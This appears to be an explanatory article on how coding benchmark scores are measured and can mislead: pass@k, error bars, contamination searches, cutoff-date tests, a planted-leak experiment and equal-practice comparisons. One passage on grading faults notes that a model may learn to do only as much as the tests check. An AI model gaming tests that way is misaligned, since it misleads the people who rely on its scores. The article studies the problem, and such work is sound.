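# When coding benchmarks become training targets: how scores mislead and how real gains are told apart

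## How coding benchmarks are scored and what can raise a score

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare language models, the AI systems that write text and program code. Software usually does the grading, and the score is a percentage. Companies also train their models on programming tasks, often of the same kind as the benchmark's and sometimes taken from the benchmark itself. A rise from 60% to 70% can therefore come from better programming, practice at one kind of task, memory of particular answers or faults in the grading, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

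In pretraining, a developer trains a model on a very large body of text and code. A shorter stage, post-training, follows. It may use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for those that succeed, for instance by passing tests. The model a training run starts from is its base model, and a version saved during the run is a checkpoint. Developers usually measure a gain as the checkpoint's score minus the base model's score.

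### Short problems and repository tasks

Most coding benchmarks consist either of short, self-contained problems or of tasks set inside a whole software project. The best-known set of short problems is HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced alongside Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Each prompt gives the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, often with examples. In one problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and the prompt includes the example that 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12 (Python counts positions from zero). The model writes the missing lines, and the grader runs them against unit tests, small programs that check whether the function returns the right results. Chen and colleagues ran the code instead of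 comparing its text with a reference answer because wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. They also wrote every problem by hand, since Codex had trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and that code included solutions to many existing exercises.

Repository tasks are closer to what a working programmer does. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects. It kept the 2,294 that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The issue reports average 195 words, and the codebases average 438,000 lines. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard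 version until fixes memorized by models and unfair tests undermined it.

One task in SWE-bench Verified is based on the issue "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames" in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django checks each new username against a pattern that permits letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches at the end of a text or just before a final line break, so a username followed by a line break passed the check.

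The model receives the issue text and the codebase as it stood before the repair. It works through a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. The model might search for "UsernameValidator", open the file that defines it, change the pattern and test the new code. The full record of these steps is called a trajectory. The model then submits a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes the human programmer's patch, known as the gold patch. The gold patch edits two lines, one for plain usernames and one for international usernames, and in each replaces the dollar sign with a symbol that matches only the end of the text.

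Grading does not involve any comparison with the gold patch. The grader applies the model's patch to the codebase and runs two sets of hidden tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the repaired code. Here, such a test would submit a username with a line break at its end and pass only if Django rejects it.
- Pass-to-pass tests already succeed on the old code and must go on succeeding. Ordinary usernames, for instance, must remain valid.

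The task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes. A patch that made Django reject all usernames would pass the fail-to-pass test but fail the others. A correct repair should pass even if it looks nothing like the gold patch. SWE-bench tasks have 121 tests on average, about nine of them fail-to-pass.

A two-line fix is not unusual. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), Brand and Denain note that the engineers who reviewed the benchmark estimated that 39% of its tasks would take less than 15 minutes and another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour.

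### One attempt or several

The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves when it attempts each one once. A model that solves 350 of 500 tasks has a pass@1 of 70%. Pass@k is more generous: it is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n attempts per task, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that pass the tests:

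pass@k = average over all tasks of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt fails, so subtracting it from one gives the share with at least one success.

If a model makes five attempts at a task and two are correct, there are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to pick two attempts and C(3, 2) = 3 ways to pick two failures, so pass@2 for that task is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. If the model fails all five attempts at a second task, that task scores zero, and the averages over the two tasks are 35% for pass@2 and 20% for pass@1. A shortcut is to compute pass@2 for the first task from its success rate of two in five, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Its result is too low because it includes pairs in which the same failed attempt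 appears twice.

The choice of k greatly changes the result. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) also measured the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, the open model DeepSWE-Preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of the tasks, and all five succeeded on only 15.5%. Comparing one model's pass@1 with another's best of several attempts is therefore of little use.

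### What a gain is made of

Suppose further training lifts a model's pass@1 on a 500-task repository benchmark from 60% to 70%. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, observe that there is no standard way to find out why a high score on SWE-bench Verified came about. Their candidates are skill that transfers to other programming work, skill confined to this family of tasks, fit to the benchmark's format or scaffold, accidental leakage of its items into the training data, and mixtures of these. Grading faults and chance belong on the list too. With invented numbers, two models could arrive at the same ten points like this:

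| Part of the gain, in points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wider programming ability | 8 | 1 |
| Practice at the task type | 1 | 4 |
| Memory of particular items | 0 | 2 |
| Scaffold and settings | 2 | 1 |
| Grading faults | 0 | 1 |
| Chance | −1 | 1 |
| Observed gain | 10 | 10 |

On new issues from other projects, with sound tests and the same settings, A would keep about eleven points and B about six. On a different kind of programming, such as writing a function from a description, A would keep eight and B one. The remaining two points for A and nine for B are benchmark fit, the part of a gain that does not carry over to other programming tasks, whatever its cause. B's training is still useful if its users mainly want issues fixed, but it would be a poor reason to choose B for anything else.

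In practice, the causes of a score gain can overlap, so they can't always be counted separately. For example, some hidden tests require a function name that the issue text never mentions, and a model that remembers the original fix will know the name. It then earns the point through both memorization and a flaw in the grading.

People often confuse memorizing a benchmark with practicing for it. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own tasks or answers, verbatim or reworded, in a model's training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the term "training on the test task" for the much broader practice of using knowledge about the evaluation tasks when training a model, and they write that it "is not a malpractice". The two are hard to separate in practice, since a large training set can hold everything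 from an exact copy of a benchmark item to a loosely similar problem.

Jimenez and colleagues, who introduced SWE-bench, also trained a model for it in a way that avoids contamination. They collected another 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 Python projects that are not in the benchmark, and fine-tuned an open model, CodeLlama, on them. Before this training, CodeLlama could not follow the instructions and typically returned placeholders or unrelated code. Afterwards, 54% of the larger version's patches could at least be applied to the codebase, compared with 43% for Claude 2, a much stronger general model of the time. But it solved only 0.7% of the tasks, while Claude 2 solved about 2%. Much of what CodeLlama learned from the training was evidently how to format a patch correctly.

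That is still a real skill, and so is finding the right file among three thousand. Training on similar tasks is legitimate and may well be the best way to make a model useful for this kind of work, but it makes the score harder to interpret. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that one model may outperform another because it has had more exposure to the test task. One remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test.

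Changing the scaffold can raise a model's score by several points without any training. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 went from 62.3% to 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified with a custom scaffold. The gap was larger for DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored 33% with Brand and Denain's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different scaffold.

Model and hardware settings also affect scores, but by varying amounts. Temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of each next word. When Bjarnason and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0, DeepSWE-Preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% on the same scaffold, but lowering it from 0.2 to 0 made no detectable difference for another model, Devstral 2. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource limits.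 The model scored 6 points higher with the most generous limit than with the strictest, partly because fewer runs crashed and partly because some solutions only work with plenty of memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

Tests that are too strict can lower a score by rejecting correct solutions, and tests that check too little can raise it by accepting incomplete ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* documents both faults in a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. A fault that changes the old and new models' scores equally doesn't affect the measured gain. It inflates the gain when it helps the new model more, for example because that model has learned to do only as much as the tests check.

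### How much is chance

For chance there is a formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. A pass rate p on n independent tasks then has a standard error of

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 70% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = √0.00042, or about 2.05 percentage points. Miller's 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from about 66% to 74%. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, the same score would have a standard error of 3.6 points and an interval from 63% to 77%.

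A gain is the difference between two uncertain scores. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which for 60% and 70% on 500 tasks is about 3.0 points. The ten-point gain would then have an interval from roughly 4 to 16 points. But both models face the same tasks and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so a paired comparison, which compares results task by task, is more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analyzed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of a single score. Using that smaller standard error narrows the interval to about 6 to 14 points. A ten-point gain on 500 tasks is therefore more than luck, though luck could account for a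 few of the points, and a three-point gain from single runs could be entirely luck.

Wang separates two sources of this uncertainty, the choice of tasks and the variation in a model's answers to the same task. Running the model again reduces only the second. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the second by running every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the gap, since the software and hardware that run a model also introduce small differences. Two runs usually diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and the small difference then grew into a different approach to the task. The models scored between about 16% and 64%, and the gap is probably smaller for models that solve nearly everything.

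Repeating a benchmark run reduces random error, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and a one-point gain about 36.

### When the score becomes the target

Developers work to raise published scores because the scores influence decisions. OpenAI reports benchmark results with each model release and uses them in its deployment and safety decisions. Customers also use scores to choose a model, as Anthropic notes, even though the top models on a leaderboard are often only a few points apart. Research teams use them to decide which training methods are worth pursuing, according to JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap*. Shibaev and colleagues describe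 entire training pipelines built to maximise SWE-bench scores.

A team can raise its score without cheating. If it tries several mixtures of training data and keeps the one with the best SWE-bench score, it will tend to end up with a mixture rich in GitHub issues. Choosing which checkpoint to release by its score also favors models suited to the benchmark, as well as those that scored high by luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and single runs scatter around their common pass rate with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues found. The highest of the ten scores will be, on average, about 2.3 points above the true rate. A team that publishes that score without running the chosen checkpoint again will tend to overstate how well the model performs on the benchmark.

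Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Machine learning long had a partial defence against this. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the traditional arrangement, in which researchers may use a training set however they like and are ranked on a separate test set. When all competitors use the same training set, none has the advantage of better training data. Developers of language models, however, choose their own training data and seldom disclose it in full, so one model can outscore another simply because its data prepared it better for the test.

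How strong a score is as evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and coding ability can't be observed directly either. Nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, and 87% of the benchmark's tasks are bug fixes. Brand and Denain conclude that near-perfect results on it would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. The same results would be much weaker evidence that models can design a new system or work on a company's private code in another language.

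Benchmark designers often don't examine whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that it did, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

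## HumanEval and MBPP: leaked problems, found and planted

HumanEval came out in July 2021. A month later, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced a larger set of the same kind, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). Crowd workers wrote its 974 Python problems, most of them one sentence long, such as a request for a function that finds the smallest number in a list. *Dr. Boot* (2025) describes a split of 374 problems for training, 90 for validation, 500 for testing and 10 for worked examples. The prompt also includes the unit tests that the answer must pass.

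To guard against leaks, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand, and Austin and colleagues checked their training data for copies of MBPP problems. These precautions could protect only the first models, because once a benchmark is public, people copy its problems and post solutions, and later models train on both.

*CodeRL* (2022) trained a model on APPS, a larger and harder set of problems, and tested it on MBPP. In an early check for overlap, it counted the lines of code that the two sets shared. About 12.6% of MBPP's programs had more than half of their lines somewhere in the APPS training data, and 514 of the 974 had none. This method is crude because it counts accidental matches on common lines such as "return result" and misses copied lines whose variables have been renamed.

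### Reworded problems

Most developers look for shared runs of words or characters instead. OpenAI counted 13 consecutive words in common as contamination for GPT-3, and 50 consecutive characters for GPT-4. By the 50-character measure, 25% of HumanEval was in GPT-4's training data. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports these figures and shows how easily a problem gets past such a filter.

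One HumanEval problem is to write a function, `sum_to_n`, that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The reference answer is one line, `return sum(range(n + 1))`. Yang and colleagues found a very similar exercise in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 training exercises generated by an OpenAI model. That exercise is to compute the "summation of all numbers between 1 to n", and its answer, `sum_all_nums`, starts at zero and adds each number in a loop. Any programmer would recognize it as the same exercise. A filter that looks for ten consecutive matching words misses it, because the longest run the two descriptions share is "1 to n". A three-word filter would catch it, but would also flag every other exercise that counts from 1 to n.

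The team then tested how much such items can raise a score. They had a strong language model rewrite the HumanEval problems with new names, a new style and a different implementation, and try again whenever the overlap check still flagged the result. They fine-tuned two sizes of the open model CodeLlama on the rewritten set and ran the original HumanEval. The larger model, with 13 billion parameters, improved from 36.0% to 81.1%, and the smaller one from 32.9% to 67.7%. GPT-4 scored 67.0% at the time. Training the larger model on solutions translated into C also raised its score, to 48.2%, even though HumanEval asks for Python.

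These models trained on a disguised copy of the whole test. A real training set is more likely to contain a few such items among millions of others, so 81.1% shows how much a leak can raise a score but is weak evidence of how much leaks usually raise scores.

Yang and colleagues proposed a two-step check for reworded test problems. A search finds the training items closest in meaning to each test item, and a strong language model then classifies each pair as the same problem or not. This method was nearly perfect on a trial set of 200 pairs, half of them rewordings and half random, while ten-word matching caught exact copies but no rewordings. On real training data, the two-step check found rewordings of 21 HumanEval problems (12.8% of the benchmark) in CodeAlpaca and of 31 problems in a small sample of the Stack, a large public collection of code.

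The CodeAlpaca result shows that HumanEval problems can end up in a training set without anyone copying them. The model that generated the exercises may have reproduced the problems from its own training data, or it may have come up with them independently, since adding the numbers from 1 to n is a standard beginner's exercise. Yang and colleagues admit that contamination is hard to define precisely, and they leave open whether two math problems that differ only in their numbers should count as the same problem.

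### Searching the training data

*Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, March 2024; published at ACL that August) examines how much leaked problems matter in models trained in the ordinary way, which a deliberate experiment can't show. It covers three families of open models whose pretraining data is public. Pythia and CodeGen-NL were trained on the Pile dataset, and StarCoderBase was trained on the Stack.

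For each problem, a program compared the reference solution with every stretch of the same length in the training code. It scored each stretch from 0 to 100, with higher scores for those that needed fewer single-character edits to match the solution. Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in student programs, then scored the 500 closest stretches by comparing their structure with the solution's, ignoring variable names. The search used the higher of the two scores.

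Comparing characters and comparing structure each catch copies that the other misses. One MBPP solution checks whether all numbers in a list are different. The Stack contains a function about graphs that does the same thing with different names. That function scores 79 by characters and 93 by structure. Another solution appears in the Stack almost word for word, but with most of its lines turned into comments, which don't run. That copy scores 91 by characters and 0 by structure.

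Riddell and colleagues counted a solution as present in the training data if its best match scored 100. By that standard, the Pile contained 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions and 3.6% of MBPP's. The Stack contained 18.9% of HumanEval's and 20.8% of MBPP's, even though it had gone through a string-matching filter for both benchmarks.

Their most striking result compares pass rates within each benchmark. They ranked the problems by the average score of the ten closest matches in a model's training data, then compared the tenth with the closest matches to the tenth with the most distant ones. For the largest model in each family, the pass rates were:

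| Model | MBPP, most similar tenth | MBPP, least similar tenth | HumanEval, most similar tenth | HumanEval, least similar tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase | 72.0% | 22.0% | 75.0% | 31.3% |
| Pythia | 40.0% | 8.0% | 56.3% | 0% |
| CodeGen-NL | 48.0% | 6.0% | 62.5% | 0% |

The gaps run from 32 percentage points, for Pythia on MBPP, to 62.5, for CodeGen-NL on HumanEval. They compare two extreme groups of problems, so they don't show that leaks added that much to any model's overall score. The groups are also small: a tenth of HumanEval is about 16 problems, and CodeGen-NL solved ten in one group and none in the other. Difficulty probably accounts for part of the gaps. Solutions with many close matches tend to be very simple functions, such as one that adds two numbers, and a model might well write those correctly even if its training data contained no copy.

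Removing the matched problems gives a better idea of how much they affect a score. Without the problems whose solutions had a perfect match, StarCoderBase's score fell from 41.6% to 33.8% on MBPP and from 30.5% to 22.6% on HumanEval. When Riddell and colleagues removed every MBPP problem with a match score above 80, StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia shrank from 23.8 points to 13.9, though the order of the models stayed the same. This filtering, too, may remove easy problems along with leaked ones.

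They could separate the two on MBPP because 104 of its 500 test problems had a perfect match in the Stack, and only two of those also had one in the Pile. If the 104 were just easy, models trained on the Pile should do well on them too. StarCoderBase, which was trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile, solved only 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole. This is good evidence that StarCoderBase's advantage came from its training data. The same comparison doesn't work on HumanEval, where 16 of the 20 solutions in the Pile were also in the Stack.

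The counts could be too high, because very short programs can have the same structure but do different things. For example, the solution that returns the last digit of a number perfectly matched a function that shifts a number's binary digits. The counts could also be too low, since the search covered only part of each collection and looked for only one correct solution per problem. Having the answer in the training data didn't guarantee success, as StarCoderBase failed some problems whose solutions had ten or more perfect matches.

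### Before and after the cutoff date

Searches like these need the training data, which the leading developers keep private. An outsider can instead probe a model for answers it has memorized, as OpenAI later did with SWE-bench Verified, or test it on problems published after its training cutoff. The training data includes little or nothing from after that date, so few, if any, of those problems can have leaked into it.

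In 2023 the engineer Horace He tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues studied this kind of pattern systematically the same year in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*. They collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and puzzles from Project Euler, a site for mathematical programming, from 2001 to 2023. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo both had a training data cutoff in September 2021, which gave the researchers what economists call a natural experiment, since the date divided the problems into two groups and nobody had to plant or remove any.

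A simple drop after the cutoff could also mean that newer problems are harder. Roberts and colleagues therefore added a second variable, the number of times each problem's name or number appears on GitHub. If a model has learned particular problems from the web, it should do better on those that appear there more often, but only if they came out before the cutoff. They estimated the effect with a regression that also took difficulty into account:

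pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × after cutoff

The multiplication lets the effects of difficulty and GitHub presence differ before and after the cutoff. For problems published before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub presence was associated with a 4.5% increase in GPT-4's odds of passing a test on Codeforces and a 47.8% increase in its odds of answering correctly on Project Euler. For later problems, there was no significant relationship. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo solved none of the 73 Project Euler puzzles from after the cutoff.

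The team found no significant change in the mix of topics or difficulty ratings, so a shift toward harder problems is a less likely explanation, though they could not rule out every other cause. Newer problems have also had less time to spread on GitHub, which makes a relationship harder to detect after the cutoff. On Codeforces, GPT-4 was the only model whose confidence intervals before and after the cutoff did not overlap.

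Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built *LiveCodeBench* around the same idea. They collected new problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and labeled each with its contest date. They score a model only on problems from after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. To compare several models, they use problems recent enough for all of them. By May 2024 the set had 511 problems, with about 17 tests each. The benchmark grows as new contests take place, and the scoring period can move forward. Other teams later did the same with repository tasks.

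The dates revealed likely leaks. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's results fell on problems dated from its stated cutoff, November 2023, onward. Most other recent models showed no comparable drop over the same months, so the problems hadn't simply become harder. The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode, while results on AtCoder stayed fairly level. Most likely, the training data included old LeetCode problems.

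Jain and colleagues also compared models' results on the easy LiveCodeBench problems and on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. Base models and the closed commercial models did about equally well on both, but many fine-tuned open models did much better on HumanEval+. The smallest instruction-tuned DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. A larger one was 4.3 points behind GPT-4-Turbo on HumanEval+ and 16.2 points behind on LiveCodeBench.

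This is benchmark fit, but the comparison doesn't show what caused it. Fine-tuning sets such as CodeAlpaca contained reworded HumanEval problems, so memorization may have contributed. The models may also have had a lot of practice writing short functions from a description. Jain and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data was not varied enough. A date check has the same limit. It rules out memorization of the exact problem, but a new contest problem can still closely resemble an old one.

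### A planted leak

The most direct way to learn what a leak does is to train the same model twice, once with the leaked problems and once without. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) did this in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, then tracked both versions through post-training. Most earlier experiments had stopped at the end of pretraining, even though developers nearly always post-train a model before anyone uses it.

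They started from four small open models that had only been pretrained: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. They pretrained each model on another 25 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with about 15 billion from web text, 6.5 billion from mathematics and 3.6 billion from code. For the contaminated version, they inserted five copies of each test item from MBPP and from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, at random places in the first 2 billion tokens. The items had the same format as the prompts in the later evaluation. More than 23 billion clean tokens followed.

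Both versions then went through the same post-training, which used the official training problems of the two benchmarks and no test items. One branch used supervised fine-tuning. The other used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns from how the attempts' rewards compare. For code, most of the reward depended on the share of tests an attempt passed. The two branches had about the same number of training steps.

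During pretraining, the contaminated model's score rose sharply when training reached the leaked items, more so on MBPP than on GSM8K. Its lead over the clean model then shrank as training continued on clean text. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, Kocyigit and Yildirim no longer found a consistent difference between the two models. Someone who tested them at that point would have concluded that the leak had done no harm.

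Post-training brought the lead back. After either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the contaminated version was more than 2 points ahead on both leaked benchmarks, except for the smallest Qwen model on GSM8K after fine-tuning. The lead reached about 4 points, also for the smallest Qwen model. Fine-tuning usually restored more of the lead than reinforcement learning did. Since post-training included no test items, the extra points must have come from something the contaminated version had retained, unless they were due to chance.

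To find out whether the contaminated models had also improved in general, Kocyigit and Yildirim tested them on two benchmarks they had not planted, HumanEval for code and GSMPlus for math. After fine-tuning, the contaminated version's lead on these was still close to zero, so its advantage was confined to the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, it was ahead on the other benchmarks as well, though by less than on the leaked ones.

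The authors conclude that reinforcement learning can turn leaked items into more general ability, but the differences between the two versions' scores are too small to establish this. The paper's 95% confidence intervals treat the two versions' results as independent. For scores around 40%, this gives the difference a margin of about 6 points either way on MBPP's 500 test problems and nearly 11 points on HumanEval's 164. A paired comparison has a smaller standard error, but the margins are still around 4 and 7.5 points. A lead of 2 to 4 points in one model could therefore be chance, and a smaller one on HumanEval certainly could be. These margins also leave out the variation that comes from training the same model again with a different random seed. The leads do mostly point the same way across models and subjects, which supports the finding. For code, even that support is thin, because the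 paper shows only the larger models, leaving out the small ones because their results were erratic.

If the effect is real, better programming is only one possible cause. The model learned the exact format of the evaluation from the leaked items, and Kocyigit and Yildirim had put HumanEval into the same format as MBPP to make the two comparable. They suspect that this familiarity, along with the high quality of the leaked problems, explains part of the gain. The math result has a further problem because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K problems, so a model that has memorized GSM8K has already seen something close to the new questions. By the standard that Yang and colleagues applied to reworded items, GSMPlus was arguably contaminated too.

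Model size complicates the result further. For math, the part of the contaminated version's lead that did not carry over was measured as its lead on GSM8K minus its lead on GSMPlus. In the larger models, this difference was bigger with fine-tuning but smaller, and even negative, with reinforcement learning. But each family had only two sizes, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. Real leaks can also be reworded, repeated more often or spread throughout pretraining.

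The contaminated version stayed ahead on the leaked benchmarks after reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show that such training removes the effect of contamination from a score. Anyone comparing that version with a clean competitor would still have been misled. The experiment also casts doubt on developers' common practice of citing a gain on a second benchmark as evidence that a gain on the first is genuine. If leaked items can raise both scores after reinforcement learning, the second gain doesn't rule out a leak as a cause of the first.

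### Checking for overlap in 2026

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much overlap checks have improved. The team generated 1,535 training tasks that a model solves by typing commands into a computer's terminal. A stronger model worked through the tasks, and the team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 of the resulting trajectories. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 41.6% to 55.8%.

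Before training, they compared the instructions of all 1,535 tasks with 3,251 items from the 12 benchmarks they planned to use. That makes almost 5 million pairs, far too many to read, so the first steps are automatic:

- A search for identical runs of 13 or 14 words, the traditional test, found none.
- A second measure, Jaccard similarity, takes all the five-word runs in two texts and divides the number they share by the number that occur in either. Identical texts score 1. The highest score for any pair was 0.006.
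- A third measure compares which words and word pairs the texts use, giving more weight to rare ones and ignoring their order. The highest score was 0.083 out of 1.
- A search for shared runs of eight symbols, designed for formulas, found 405 pairs. Most short runs of this kind are common formulas or commands, so they served only as leads.

A language model then read both tasks in full for the closest pairs by each measure, 190 in all. It compared their goals, starting conditions, data and constraints, and was told to flag a pair if one task was a paraphrase of the other or the same problem under new names. Shared tools or subject matter were not enough. It flagged none, and Zou and colleagues kept all their tasks. This is essentially the two-step method from 2023, with several low-compute searches instead of one.

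Such a check can't catch a pair that the searches miss, because the model reads only the pairs they find. All four searches depend on shared words or symbols, and a thorough rewording may have few of either. The search by meaning that Yang and colleagues used would be a sensible addition. Zou and colleagues also compared only the task descriptions. Riddell and colleagues had searched pretraining code for benchmark solutions, but Zou and colleagues didn't do the same with the trajectories, which make up most of the training text.

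The check's larger gap is that it covers only the tasks the team added, not the data on which Qwen3.5 had already trained. That data could include test items, since some of the 12 benchmarks, such as GSM8K, have been public since 2021. In the planted-leak experiment, clean fine-tuning brought back an advantage from items that a model had trained on much earlier. A developer can therefore report truthfully that its new training data contains no test items and still publish a gain that comes partly from an old leak. Comparing the score with the base model's doesn't solve this, because the leak may not have raised the base model's score.

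## Giving every model the same practice before the test

Comparing two models can mislead even when neither has trained on any test items, because one may have had more practice at the same kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much this training on the test task matters by giving every model a large amount of the same practice before comparing their scores.

### Older and newer models

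The researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that test general knowledge, and GSM8K, the school math problems from the planted-leak experiment. They split the models at November 2023, because around that time developers began to report pretraining methods that also prepare a model for tests. Some developers mixed instructions and answers into the pretraining data. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by how trial models scored on benchmarks.

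Models also differ in how much computation went into them, so the team compared newer and older models at equal compute, using a regression:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
- C is its pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.
- cₑ is the point on the logarithmic scale where models begin to do better than guessing. Below it, the "max" term is zero.
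- α is the rise in accuracy for each further unit of log C.
- N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% for questions with four options.
- ε is random error.

The scores of an old model and a new model with the same compute differ only by θ and the error. If θ is 0.07, the newer model should score about 7 points higher.

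The team estimated θ twice, first for the models as released and then after fine-tuning all of them on the same data. For MMLU, this data was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 math problems with solutions. The estimates, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer models' lead, after the same fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
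| Older models' lead over unpracticed copies of themselves | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same lead, after fine-tuning both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Newer models had a large, statistically significant lead before the fine-tuning, but it nearly disappeared afterwards. Older models improved far more, and some went from guessing to a respectable score. The newer ones gained little, presumably because their developers had already trained them on similar material.

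The last two rows come from a control experiment that used only older models. The team first fine-tuned one group on the task data but not the other, which gave the first group a lead similar to that of new models over old ones. The team then fine-tuned both groups, and the lead disappeared. So the method can remove an advantage known to come from practice.

Leaked test questions could also explain the newer models' lead, but a second experiment makes that less likely. ARC and HellaSwag are two other sets of questions with four possible answers each. In their usual form, the prompt doesn't list the answers, and the grader checks which one the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In this form, newer models led by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the prompt listed the four answers and the model had to pick one, as in MMLU, the leads grew to 12.0 and 11.4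 points. The questions were the same, so having memorized them would probably have helped in both forms. The newer models were evidently better at multiple-choice tests. Fine-tuning every model on the MMLU practice data, which contained neither benchmark's test questions, reduced the leads to about one point.

This second experiment is more convincing than the GSM8K result because it changes only the format. A model that trains on 600,000 worked math problems may well learn some mathematics along with how to present an answer. If so, the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K could have been partly a lead in mathematics, which the older models then made up in training. Equal scores after practice show that practice is enough to close the gap, but not that the gap was only a matter of format.

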